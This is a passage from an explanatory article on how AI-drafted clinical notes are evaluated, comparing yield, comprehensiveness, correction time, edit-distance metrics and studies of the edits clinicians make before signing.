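| Cluster2Sent, T5 | 68.0% | 72.9% |

T5 ranks first regardless of the overlap, because its lowest possible figure exceeds the highest for either of the others. Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator would almost certainly still rank above the baseline, because their ranges share only half a point. The order would reverse only if nearly all of the baseline's irrelevant and misfiled sentences were already deletions and nearly all of Cluster2Sent's were not.

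The stricter rule could lower the baseline's yield the most, because raters judged 5.9% of its sentences to be in the wrong section, compared with 3.1% of T5's. This is probably because Cluster2Sent picked out lines for each section separately, while the baseline had to sort everything as it wrote. The original definition ignored misplacement, so it may have slightly understated the benefit of working section by section.

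### Correct notes that leave things out

A draft can have a high yield and still be a poor record of the consultation, because deleting bad sentences does not add missing ones. Raters scored comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.44 for the baseline, 2.42 for Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator and 2.76 for Cluster2Sent with T5. Yield rose by almost 13 points in the published averages, while comprehensiveness stayed below the scale's midpoint of 3.

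Of the two pointer-generator systems, Cluster2Sent left the editor with 44% more correct sentences per note than the baseline after deletions, yet raters considered its notes no more comprehensive. Perhaps a single score from 1 to 5 is too crude to detect the difference. Or perhaps the additional sentences covered minor details, or spread the same facts over more sentences, while the important omissions remained. The published data don't show which explanation is right. Length was also a poor guide to completeness in the study by Moramarco and colleagues, where longer notes had no fewer omissions and, if anything, slightly more.

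Making a note more complete can make it less accurate. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models rewrite existing clinical notes. Rewriting differs from drafting a note from a conversation, but the output can be wrong or incomplete in the same ways. When a model rewrote long notes in one go, 90% of the facts in its versions were correct, but those versions contained only 31% of the facts in the originals. When it rewrote the notes in chunks, accuracy dropped to 87% and coverage rose to 79%. A measure like yield would score the first method higher, even though it left out more than two thirds of the original facts.

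### The same test on business meetings

Krishna and colleagues repeated their evaluation on summaries of 20 business meetings from the AMI corpus, a public collection of recordings. The average yields were 27.2% for the baseline, 30.2% for Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator and 59.5% for Cluster2Sent with T5.

The systems ranked in the same order as on the medical notes, but they failed in different ways. Just over half of the baseline's sentences were repetitive. See and colleagues had identified this weakness in such models and proposed having the model keep track of what it has already summarised. Krishna and colleagues used a version of this remedy in training, but it evidently wasn't enough. Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator largely avoided repetition, but 37% of its sentences were incoherent. With T5, repetitive and incoherent sentences together made up 11%.

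As with the medical notes, the share of false sentences barely changed: 17% for the baseline, 21% with the pointer-generator and 18% with T5. But T5 improved more than fluency, because among sentences that were readable and not repeated, the share judged true rose from 46% for the baseline to 67%. The number of true sentences per summary rose from about four and a half to more than 11, and this time the raters' comprehensiveness score rose too, from 2.30 to 3.75. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 meetings, but they show that yield and comprehensiveness can rise together when a system replaces repeated or garbled sentences with new information.

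### What yield measures in a fluent draft

In 2021, good systems differed from bad ones mainly in how many incoherent sentences they wrote, but current scribes seldom write them. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 AI-drafted notes with clinicians' own notes from the same appointments. Raters gave the AI notes an average of 4.56 out of 5 for comprehensibility and the clinicians' notes 4.33.

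Repetition has been harder to reduce. It was slightly more common in T5's drafts than in the baseline's, and the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed still complained about redundancy and plans that appear more than once. So the yield of a modern draft depends mainly on how often it repeats itself and how often it is wrong. Two drafts could both have a yield of 95% even though one repeats a few symptoms and the other gets a few doses wrong. Reporting the labels separately would let readers tell such drafts apart, with no extra work for raters, who have to assign the labels anyway.

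If a system also produces no repeated sentences, yield is the share of sentences that are true, and that share is now high. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. On that figure, more than 98% of sentences would count as true.

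Small differences near the top of the scale are hard to measure. A researcher would need about 200 sentences from each system to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap between the baseline and T5 in 2021. About 3,800 from each would be needed for the same chance of telling a yield of 97% from one of 98%. Both figures are likely too low, because they are based on the assumption that the sentences in a note are independent of one another.

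Rating more sentences won't help if the raters disagree about what is false. *CARE* (2026) reports that three labellers found 14, 12 and 6 hallucinations in one set of 228 sentences from medical summaries. The share of acceptable sentences therefore ranged from 94% to 97%, depending on the labeller. A developer claiming a two-point improvement in yield would have to show that the same people rated both versions, preferably without knowing which was which.

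A fraction is more useful than a simple pass or fail. Gupta and colleagues used AI judges to check 1,446 notes from Suki's product that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5. A rule that failed any note in which the judges found a hallucination would have failed 86% of them. When the researchers instead averaged the frequencies of each kind of defect, the average fell steadily as the clinicians' ratings rose, although the correlation was weak (−0.15).

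The same data suggest that yield now misses more than it captures, because unsupported sentences lower it but missing facts do not. In the notes that clinicians had given the top rating, the AI judges found about 6% of sentences unsupported and about 21% of the relevant facts missing.

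## How long does it take to correct a draft?

The most direct way to measure how much work a draft needs is to time someone correcting it. Translators call this post-editing. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to machine translation, where people have long corrected a computer's output before anyone else sees it. One measure from that field compares how much text an experienced translator can translate in a given time with how much machine output the same person can correct in the same time.

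Weather forecasters were working in a similar way by 2003. At Weathernews, a private forecasting company, a program drafted about 150 marine forecasts a day for offshore oil rigs, and forecasters corrected them before they went to clients. Researchers analysed 2,728 of these forecasts but had no record of how long the corrections took, so they estimated the effort by assuming that adding or replacing a word took five times as much as deleting one. By that estimate, correcting a draft took about 15% as much effort as writing the forecast from scratch. The amount of editing depended heavily on the forecaster, with one changing 4% of phrases and another 93%. Many changes were a matter of taste. For example, three forecasters usually replaced "easing" with "decreasing".

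Researchers had rarely used post-editing to evaluate summaries. Moramarco and colleagues suggest this is because an editor must first read the whole document, which removes much of the benefit of having a summary. A doctor correcting a clinical note doesn't have this problem because they have just had the conversation that the note summarises.

### Three doctors and three consultations

The 2021 study was a small pilot at Babylon Health, a British company that offered consultations by video. Three doctors each listened to recordings of the same three mock consultations. After each recording, they wrote the history and examination part of the note themselves, then corrected three existing versions in random order. Two of the versions came from AI models. The third was by the doctor who had conducted the consultation, although the researchers told the participants that all three were AI-generated.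 Screen recordings supplied the times, shown here in minutes and seconds:

| Consultation | Doctor | Writing a note | Correcting AI draft A | Correcting AI draft B | Correcting the human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2:14 | 1:26 | 0:55 | 1:03 |
| 1 | B | 4:02 | 4:30 | 4:16 | 2:44 |
| 1 | C | 3:51 | 1:43 | 2:35 | 1:45 |
| 2 | A | 4:02 | 0:38 | 1:04 | 0:50 |
| 2 | B | 3:19 | 2:31 | 2:51 | 1:43 |
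| 2 | C | 2:26 | 1:10 | 1:16 | 0:42 |
| 3 | A | 4:17 | 1:59 | 2:15 | 0:45 |
| 3 | B | 4:21 | 4:04 | 3:32 | 4:17 |
| 3 | C | 3:53 | – | – | – |

Correcting the AI draft was faster than writing the note for 14 of the 16 drafts with a recorded time. Correction took an average of 2 minutes 18 seconds over those drafts, compared with 3 minutes 34 seconds for writing the corresponding notes.

The time saved by correcting a draft instead of writing a note varied greatly between doctors. Doctor A, who wrote short notes and corrected only serious problems in the drafts, saved 61% on average. Doctor B, who edited extensively, saved only 7% and took longer to correct both drafts of the first consultation than to write a note.

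The last row has gaps because Doctor C became so frustrated with one draft that they pasted in their own note instead. All three of Doctor C's editing times for that consultation are missing, although the researchers describe only one abandoned draft. Leaving out a draft that was too poor to correct makes post-editing look better than it was. In a real clinic, a doctor who abandons a draft has already spent time reading it and still has to write the note.

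The order of the tasks also affects the comparison. The doctors always wrote their own note first, so they had already worked out what it should contain when they saw the drafts. This probably made correcting faster, though it could have slowed them if a draft was organised differently from their own note. They were also getting used to the task. The first consultation took an average of 36 minutes, including listening and scoring, and the later ones took 23.

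Timing alone doesn't measure mental effort. One of the doctors was concerned that correcting a note might take less time than writing one but more mental effort, because doctors have to read, understand and judge text they didn't write.

### Five GPs and 1,425 corrected notes

The next study, by Moramarco and colleagues in 2022, was far larger. Five GPs worked through all 57 mock consultations, while the pilot had used only three of them. For each consultation, every GP corrected five notes: four AI drafts, sampled from ten models, and the consulting doctor's own note. The GPs corrected 1,425 notes in total, and each spent about 30 hours on the work over eight weeks. They did not know that a human had written one note in each set.

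The GPs first listened to the recording and took notes, which stayed on their screen throughout. They then corrected each draft in an editor that tracked their changes and recorded the time. Finally, they copied the errors they had found into separate tables for incorrect statements and omissions. The drafts covered only the Subjective part of the SOAP note. These are the averages per note:

| | Human notes | AI drafts |
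|---|---|---|
| Time to correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length | 16.9 sentences | 21.5 sentences |

Moramarco and colleagues made a different comparison from the pilot's. They found that GPs took 40 seconds longer to correct AI drafts than to correct notes written by a doctor. They did not report how long the GPs would have taken to write the notes themselves, so it is unclear from their results whether the drafts saved time. The models were also much weaker than those in current scribes.

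The AI drafts contained twice as many errors as the human notes, an average of 10.5 compared with 5.2, but took only 41% longer to correct. Reading a note and checking it against the consultation takes time even if nothing is wrong. If correction time rises linearly with the number of errors, these averages imply about 7.5 seconds per additional error and nearly a minute for a note with no errors. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points and ignores the greater length of the AI drafts. But it suggests that better models will reduce correction time by a smaller percentage than they reduce errors, as long as doctors keep checking the whole note.

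### Adding text takes longer than deleting it

Moramarco and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between correction time and the other measures to find out what made a note slow to correct. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. For error count and correction time, it is 1 if notes with more errors always take longer to correct, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with correction time |
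|---|---|
| Length of the note | 0.41 |
| Incorrect statements | 0.60 |
| Omissions | 0.78 |
| Incorrect statements and omissions together | 0.83 |

Omissions predicted correction time better than incorrect statements did. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that this is because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. The weather researchers had assumed something similar when they gave additions five times the weight of deletions.

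The rules for counting errors may have strengthened the link. Suppose a draft says the patient had no blood in their stool, when the patient reported streaks of fresh blood on wiping. The GPs had instructions to log this as both an incorrect statement and an omission, because the correction needs additional detail. A wrong number counted only as an incorrect statement. Some "omissions" were therefore details needed to correct false statements, rather than facts the draft had just left out. Both kinds of omission still required the GP to type something new.

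Yield ignores omissions because it assumes an editor who only deletes, yet omissions predict correction time better than incorrect statements do. Moramarco and colleagues did not test yield, which also depends on repetition. But if each incorrect statement in their study made one sentence unusable, an editor who only deleted would have three times as much to remove from the average AI draft as from the average human note. The GPs, who also had to read the notes and add what was missing, took only 1.4 times as long to correct the AI drafts as the human notes.

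The gap between deleting text and fully editing a note can be even wider in practice. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI-drafted notes and deleted only 2,274. They added a median of 50 words per note, but deleted nothing in at least half of the notes.

### Can software estimate the work?

Timing doctors is expensive, so developers would like a program that estimates correction time from the text alone. The simplest measure it could use is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

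Edit distance measures how much text changes, regardless of how much the change matters. The following corrections to the invented cough note illustrate this. The first two are variations on the losartan prescription in the first section's draft, and the last two come from the draft itself.

| Correction | Edit distance | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Change "losartan 5 mg" to "losartan 50 mg" | 1 | Makes the dose ten times higher |
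| Change "50 mg once daily" to "50 mg daily" | 5 | None |
| Add "Amlodipine caused ankle swelling." | 33 | Warns the next doctor about a side effect |
| Delete "Cough is dry and troublesome at night." | 38 | Removes a repetition |

The most dangerous error has the smallest edit distance. Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of effort. A doctor can delete a 38-character sentence in a moment with a mouse, but typing a 33-character sentence takes several seconds, and the doctor has to remember the fact first.

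The examples that Moramarco and colleagues used to train their GPs include a similar mismatch between the size of an edit and its importance. The researchers marked an error as critical when it changed a history of diarrhoea from 3 days to 13, a difference of one character, but as not critical when it changed a Mexican takeaway to a Chinese one, a difference of seven.

Even so, edit distance did surprisingly well when they tested 18 automatic metrics against the GPs' correction times. Its main rival was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, so that a draft can get credit for saying the same thing differently. Every metric needs a reference note for comparison, and the researchers tried three kinds. The table shows the Spearman correlations with correction time for edit distance, BERTScore and ROUGE-1, the measure of shared words described earlier:

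| Reference note | Edit distance | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft after the GP had corrected it | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| The consulting doctor's note | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The GP's own notes on the recording | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Edit distance was more closely related to correction time than BERTScore was, whichever of the three references was used. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that this is because edit distance and correction time both reflect the work of turning one text into another. BERTScore was more closely related to omissions and to the total number of errors when the researchers averaged the scores from the three references, but edit distance was more closely related to both when they used the best of the three scores.

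The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between these two metrics. All the metrics did best with the corrected draft as the reference, as expected, since the distance from a draft to its corrected version reflects what the GP changed. This reference is useful for measuring correction work already done, but not for a developer who wants to avoid asking doctors to correct the drafts.

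The other two references are more realistic tests of prediction, and most metrics did poorly with them. Counting the sentences in a note, which needs no reference, gave a correlation of 0.41. With the consulting doctor's note as the reference, only edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR did better, and METEOR only barely. With the GP's own notes as the reference, only edit distance did better. Even the results for the consulting doctor's note may be too favourable, because that note was also one of the five that the GPs corrected. It matched the reference perfectly and was usually quicker to correct than the AI drafts.

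No metric has proved reliable across different kinds of medical text. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 metrics with human counts of correct, invented and missing facts in seven datasets. The comparison did not include edit distance or correction times. One version of ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.78 with overall factual accuracy in full consultation notes, but at only 0.40 in summaries that averaged 15 words.

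The higher figure may be partly due to the choice of reference. It came from a collection whose reference notes were written by people starting from AI drafts, and Ben Abacha and colleagues point out that this makes shared wording more likely. A metric can also detect one kind of error and miss another. In the short summaries, one version of BERTScore correlated strongly with missing facts (−0.71) but almost not at all with invented ones (0.02).

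Edit distance is still useful for describing corrections after the fact. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* used it to compare AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Edits changed a smaller share of the AI text (31.5%) than of the physicians' text (44.8%), but the number of character edits per summary did not differ significantly (617 for AI and 782 for physicians). By a separate measure, the meaning of the AI summaries changed by only 2.4%, which suggests that most of the edits were to wording.

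### Timed tests of newer systems

More recent studies have timed doctors correcting drafts from large language models. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) reported the biggest saving in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, took an hour's break, and then corrected AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. The study had the same order problem as the 2021 pilot, so some of the saving probably came from the AI and some from the doctors having just written notes on the same patients.

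Doctors can correct a draft quickly and still miss errors. One of the Seoul drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this error, but the least experienced left it in.

*Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* (van Buchem, Kant and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in the Netherlands, shows how large a practice effect can be. Medical students wrote summaries of four mock consultations, corrected AI drafts for eight more, and then wrote another four summaries. The median time for writing a summary without AI fell from 246 seconds in the first batch to 188 in the second. If a study always had participants write summaries before correcting AI drafts, a fall of that size could easily be mistaken for time saved by AI.

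The students corrected the drafts between the two batches, so the practice effect should have roughly cancelled out. Correcting a draft took a median of 152 seconds, compared with 202 seconds for writing a summary without one, counting both batches. (The study's abstract gives 186 seconds for correcting, but that matches the median for writing and correcting combined.) As in the 2021 pilot, the benefit varied from person to person. Five of the 18 students who finished took longer to correct drafts than to write summaries, although the differences for individual students were not statistically significant.

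The cleanest way to avoid the order problem is to have some doctors write from scratch and others correct drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen doctors in the eye department each produced a discharge summary and a referral for six simulated patients. One group corrected AI drafts, and the other started from blank templates. The drafts came from a small, fast model that extracted information from the patient's record rather than from a conversation.

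Doctors with drafts finished the summaries 59 seconds faster but took 53 seconds longer over the referrals. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a substantial effect. For summaries, the plausible range ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower.

Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals took longer because doctors word them more individually, so drafts based on a fixed template need more rewriting. The order of the documents may also have contributed, because everyone did the summary first, and a doctor who had just written one from scratch would have known the case well when they started the referral. The extra time may have been worthwhile, since specialists who didn't know how each referral had been produced rated the corrected ones higher (8.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8).

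### What counts as time saved

AI scribes may reduce typing without saving time overall. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), Murray, Ha and colleagues filmed nine family doctors in Toronto during simulated appointments, half of which used an AI scribe. They report that scribes cut documentation time by 69%, but they count only typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation, not reading the draft. Typing fell from an average of 329 seconds to 99. The time between the end of the conversation and the completed note, which includes reviewing the draft, rose from 155 seconds to 209, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The total length of the appointment did not change significantly.

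These figures make sense given when doctors normally write. Without a scribe, the doctors in Toronto did more than half of their typing while the patient was still talking. Doctors in real clinics often do the same. In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), six of the seven clinicians interviewed at Babylon said that short appointments forced them to take notes during the conversation. A scribe therefore moves some of the work from the appointment to the minutes afterwards. Experiments in which doctors start writing only after listening to a recording can't capture this shift.

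In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 real appointments. Documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5 with a scribe, including the time spent waiting for the draft, correcting it and copying it into the record. Seven of the nine clinicians were faster, but the total time per patient hardly changed. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions to do with the scribe, so newcomers might save less.

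These studies largely didn't test the doctor's worry from 2021 about mental effort. Takayama and colleagues suggest that a draft may reduce the effort of finding and organising information, but they didn't measure it. However, two of the seven clinicians whom Knoll and colleagues interviewed said that taking notes helped them organise their thoughts and reach a plan.

Checking a draft can take effort even when there is little to correct. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report a significant saving in time. They were responsible for the whole report, so they still had to check the content they left unchanged.

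## What do clinicians change before they sign?

A clinic that uses an AI scribe every day can keep both the draft of each note and the version the clinician signed. Software can compare thousands of these pairs without paid raters or staged consultations, and the edits come from the clinicians who saw the patients. The amount of editing does not reliably measure how many errors the drafts contained, because clinicians often change correct text and sometimes sign text that is wrong.

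### Sorting edits by purpose

*Actionable Feedback*, by researchers affiliated with Abridge, draws on 30,000 visits that clinicians documented with a commercial scribe, presumably Abridge's own, between 2023 and 2026. The visits covered more than 50 specialties at several American institutions. The researchers looked only at the Assessment and Plan.

The researchers counted *atomic edits*, defined as the smallest changes to the text that serve a single purpose. If a doctor corrects the dose of losartan and also replaces "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", that makes two atomic edits. If she chooses a different drug and has to change the dose to match, that is one edit, because one decision led to both changes. The text doesn't show the doctor's reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, infer the purpose of each edit from the note before and after editing.

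They then classified edits along three axes:

- *Clinical or non-clinical*: a clinical edit changes the medical content, while a non-clinical edit changes only the format, order or style.
- *Grounded or ungrounded*: a clinical edit is grounded if the information the model received can explain it, and ungrounded if it can't.
- *Global or personal*: a global edit would improve the note for clinicians in general, while a personal edit reflects the habits of one clinician or group.

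Clinical edits have five subtypes, shown here with changes to the invented cough note:

| Subtype | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error correction | Changes a detail that conflicts with the model's input | "losartan 15 mg" becomes "losartan 50 mg" |
| Omission correction | Adds relevant information that the draft lacks | Adds "Amlodipine caused ankle swelling" |
| Condensation | Removes information that is correct but unnecessary | Deletes the second description of the cough |
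| Specificity adjustment | Replaces lay or vague wording with clinical terms or exact details | "high blood pressure" becomes "hypertension" |
| Confidence-level adjustment | Makes a statement more or less certain | "probably due to ramipril" becomes "possibly due to ramipril" |

Deleting the invented "Non-smoker" doesn't fit neatly into any category. It doesn't correct a factual error under this definition, because nobody mentioned smoking and so the statement doesn't conflict with the conversation. It doesn't remove correct but unnecessary information either. A classification designed for edits can therefore fail to identify invented statements clearly, although they are among the errors that matter most to people who rate drafts.

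### Edits that use information the model never had

A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the visit, a finding she didn't say aloud, or advice from a colleague. These edits aren't grounded in the visit conversation, but they aren't evidence that the model made an error.

Suppose the scribe had correctly recorded the losartan dose as 50 mg. After the visit, the doctor checks the patient's record, sees that her kidneys work poorly, and phones her to lower the dose to 25 mg. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows a changed dose, just as it would if the scribe had recorded the wrong one. Yet the draft matched the conversation, and no improvement to the model could have produced the signed version from the recording.

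The estimate that more than 45% of notes contain at least one ungrounded edit is rough. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed 20 encounters and judged the tagger right in 80% of them. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%. With only 20 encounters, the tagger's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the result between 33% and 52%. The true share could be higher because the calculation ignores ungrounded edits in notes the tagger didn't flag. Ungrounded edits may be less common in other parts of the note, because the Assessment and Plan depends most on the doctor's own judgement.

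The other labels are uncertain too. In a test on simulated edits to hospital summaries, the researchers' tagger matched experts on whether the change was clinical for 18 of 24 edits. For grounding, it matched them on 117 of 150 edits to one model's drafts. Its choice between global and personal matched theirs on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on 16 of the 25.

### Training a model on edits

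Developers would like to use signed notes as examples of what the model should have written. But a signed note may contain a test result that the model never received, and a model trained on many such notes may learn to make up results.

*Actionable Feedback* used simulated edits because real ones are not public. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for the same stay. The researchers then trained the small models on the edited drafts.

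Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to what clinicians had written, but made them less faithful to the records. On a 1-to-5 scale, average accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for one model, from 2.92 to 1.95 for another, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for the third. When the researchers reversed the ungrounded edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy.

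Nurse practitioners who compared summaries of ten hospital stays reached similar conclusions. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without the ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original in nine of the ten cases.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how severe it would be for a scribe that works from conversations. MIMIC-III may also lack some information that the clinicians had, so some edits may have looked ungrounded only because the supporting record was missing.

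Included Health, an American telehealth company, has trained a model on real edits. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), all employees of the company, first compared the history section of its scribe's drafts with the versions that clinicians submitted. The drafts averaged 1,215 characters, 4% more than the submitted versions' 1,169. The two versions also scored high on a measure of similarity in meaning, and Morse and colleagues concluded that clinicians edited mainly for brevity.

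The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A doctor who deletes 200 characters and types 150 new ones has changed much of the note but shortened it by only 50. The researchers also treated the submitted note as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every draft. They could not check the notes against the conversations, because the company doesn't keep transcripts.

They then trained a small model on about 130,000 pairs of drafts and submitted notes to make the clinicians' usual edits automatically. The model shortened the history by 17%, more than four times as much as the clinicians had. It also removed some "pertinent negatives". These record the absence of a symptom to help rule out a diagnosis, as "no fever" does in the cough note. The model had apparently learned to cut text without learning which text clinicians keep.

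### What clinicians edit, and why

The most detailed studies of edits come from the University of California, Irvine, whose clinics have used two commercial scribes. The studies probably share many of the same notes, so they don't confirm one another independently. The earliest, *From Conversation to Chart* (2026), found that clinicians edited most notes before signing and edited the Assessment and Plan most heavily, according to a later interview study by Guo and colleagues. The signed notes were modestly shorter than the drafts.

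To find out what the edits were about, Guo and colleagues had eight coders sort 713 edited passages from the 200 notes described earlier. A passage could fall into several categories:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
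| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

Most edits therefore concerned medical content, but they didn't necessarily correct errors. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (an epilepsy drug, taken twice a day), probably correcting a mishearing. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks about the examination with measurements for each finger, which may never have come up in the conversation.

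The researchers did not have the recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages describe edits, not drafts in general. The coders' agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance.

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge and grouped their reasons for editing notes into four categories. Twenty-six clinicians mentioned making the note more professional and quicker to read. Adding precision for the specialty and meeting billing and legal requirements were mentioned by 25 each. Only 17 mentioned correcting errors to keep the record accurate.

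These are counts of people, so they don't show how many edits each reason accounts for. The researchers may also have prompted some answers, because they showed participants sample edits that matched patterns from their own earlier work. Still, if errors were the main reason for editing, more than 17 of the 30 clinicians would probably have mentioned them.

Some of the errors were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another picked up a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy when a nurse came into the room. Other edits had little to do with the scribe's accuracy. A neurosurgeon said notes have to show how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried, because insurers want this before they approve an operation. Another specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis is wrong.

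### Plainer words and more cautious ones

Two larger studies used software to look for specific wording changes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clinicians replace patients' everyday expressions with medical terms. It compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from 34,726 visits in which 241 clinicians used Abridge. The software used a dictionary that linked 71,386 lay expressions to clinical equivalents. It counted a replacement when a lay expression disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared there for the first time.

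It found such replacements in only 5.8% of sections. Some were textbook examples, but "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in just ten sections, while "therapy" became "treatment" in 99. The method misses a replacement if the lay expression remains elsewhere in the section or if the draft already contains the clinical term, so the true share is probably higher.

The signed notes at Irvine contained 28% fewer lay terms than the drafts, but also 29% fewer clinical terms. If clinicians had mainly been translating lay language into clinical language, clinical terms should have increased, so they seem mostly to have been cutting text. The cuts look much deeper than at Included Health, although the Irvine study counted terms and the Included Health study counted characters. Some of the drop at Irvine may also come from sections that clinicians discarded altogether.

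Zhou and colleagues studied changes in hedging, meaning words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" and "may". They looked for 536 terms, focusing on passages that clinicians had rewritten. Of 62,811 pairs of sections, 4,803 had hedging in these passages only after the edit, and 3,135 had it only before. About 90% of the sections had no hedging-related replacement.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain. The number of hedging terms rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but sections with hedging before or after the edit also grew by 55%, from an average of 12.8 words to 19.8. Clinicians therefore did not use more hedging terms per word, which weakens the evidence that they made the drafts less certain.

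Individual replacements fit the researchers' conclusion better. The most common, "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times, and clinicians complained in interviews that the scribe turned their tentative diagnoses into definite ones. A doctor who restores a "possibly" that she said aloud is correcting an error. But her edit would look the same in a comparison of texts as a change to an accurate draft, such as when a doctor told the patient that the cause was a slipped disc but prefers to write "likely" in the record.

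### Heavily edited drafts can be accurate

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that measured both the quality of draft notes and how much they were edited. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 drafts from their own visits for four kinds of error: omissions, hallucinations, bias, and real information from the visit that the draft misused or attributed to the wrong person. A draft with no concerns scored 4, and more severe errors lowered the score more. The scribe's vendor separately supplied the percentage of words changed in 960 notes.

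Clinicians changed 9% of the words in the median note. The most heavily edited notes came from ear, nose and throat doctors. They changed a median of 34.4% of the words, yet all 26 drafts they rated scored a perfect 4. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, but at least one of their drafts scored as low as 1.8.

This is the best available evidence that doctors may rewrite drafts they consider accurate, but it comes from only three otolaryngologists, and the vendor had editing data for just 21 of their notes. Taylor and colleagues also did not link the ratings to the editing data, so the heavily edited notes may not be the ones that received perfect scores. The doctors may also have rated the drafts leniently.

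Physicians who used the same product differed widely in how much they edited, from an average of 1.9% of words changed for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty may not account for that range, since Cho and colleagues found no significant difference between specialties in how intensively clinicians at Irvine edited. They did identify 28 clinicians, out of 207, who cut far more terms than most of their colleagues. If a hospital used the amount of editing as an error rate, its scribe could therefore look better or worse depending on which doctors used it.

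Like edit distance, the percentage of words changed doesn't reflect how much an edit matters. In the cough note, correcting the dose changes less than 2% of the words, while deleting the harmless repetition changes 14%.

### Unedited drafts can be wrong

Clinicians at Davis left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a study of a single medical group, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. Clinicians may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they didn't read it carefully. Even when they change less than a quarter of a note, the text they change could include a dangerous error.

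In the Davis ratings, physicians had at least one concern about 32% of the drafts they rated, most often an omission. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could have posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Because the two sets of data are not linked, it is unclear whether errors like these remained in the unedited notes.

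At Irvine, Cho and colleagues found four clinicians, each contributing more than ten note sections, who accepted their drafts essentially unchanged every time. If drafts there had problems anywhere near as often as at Davis, all four are unlikely to have received only flawless ones. Comparing their drafts with the signed notes would still show no errors.

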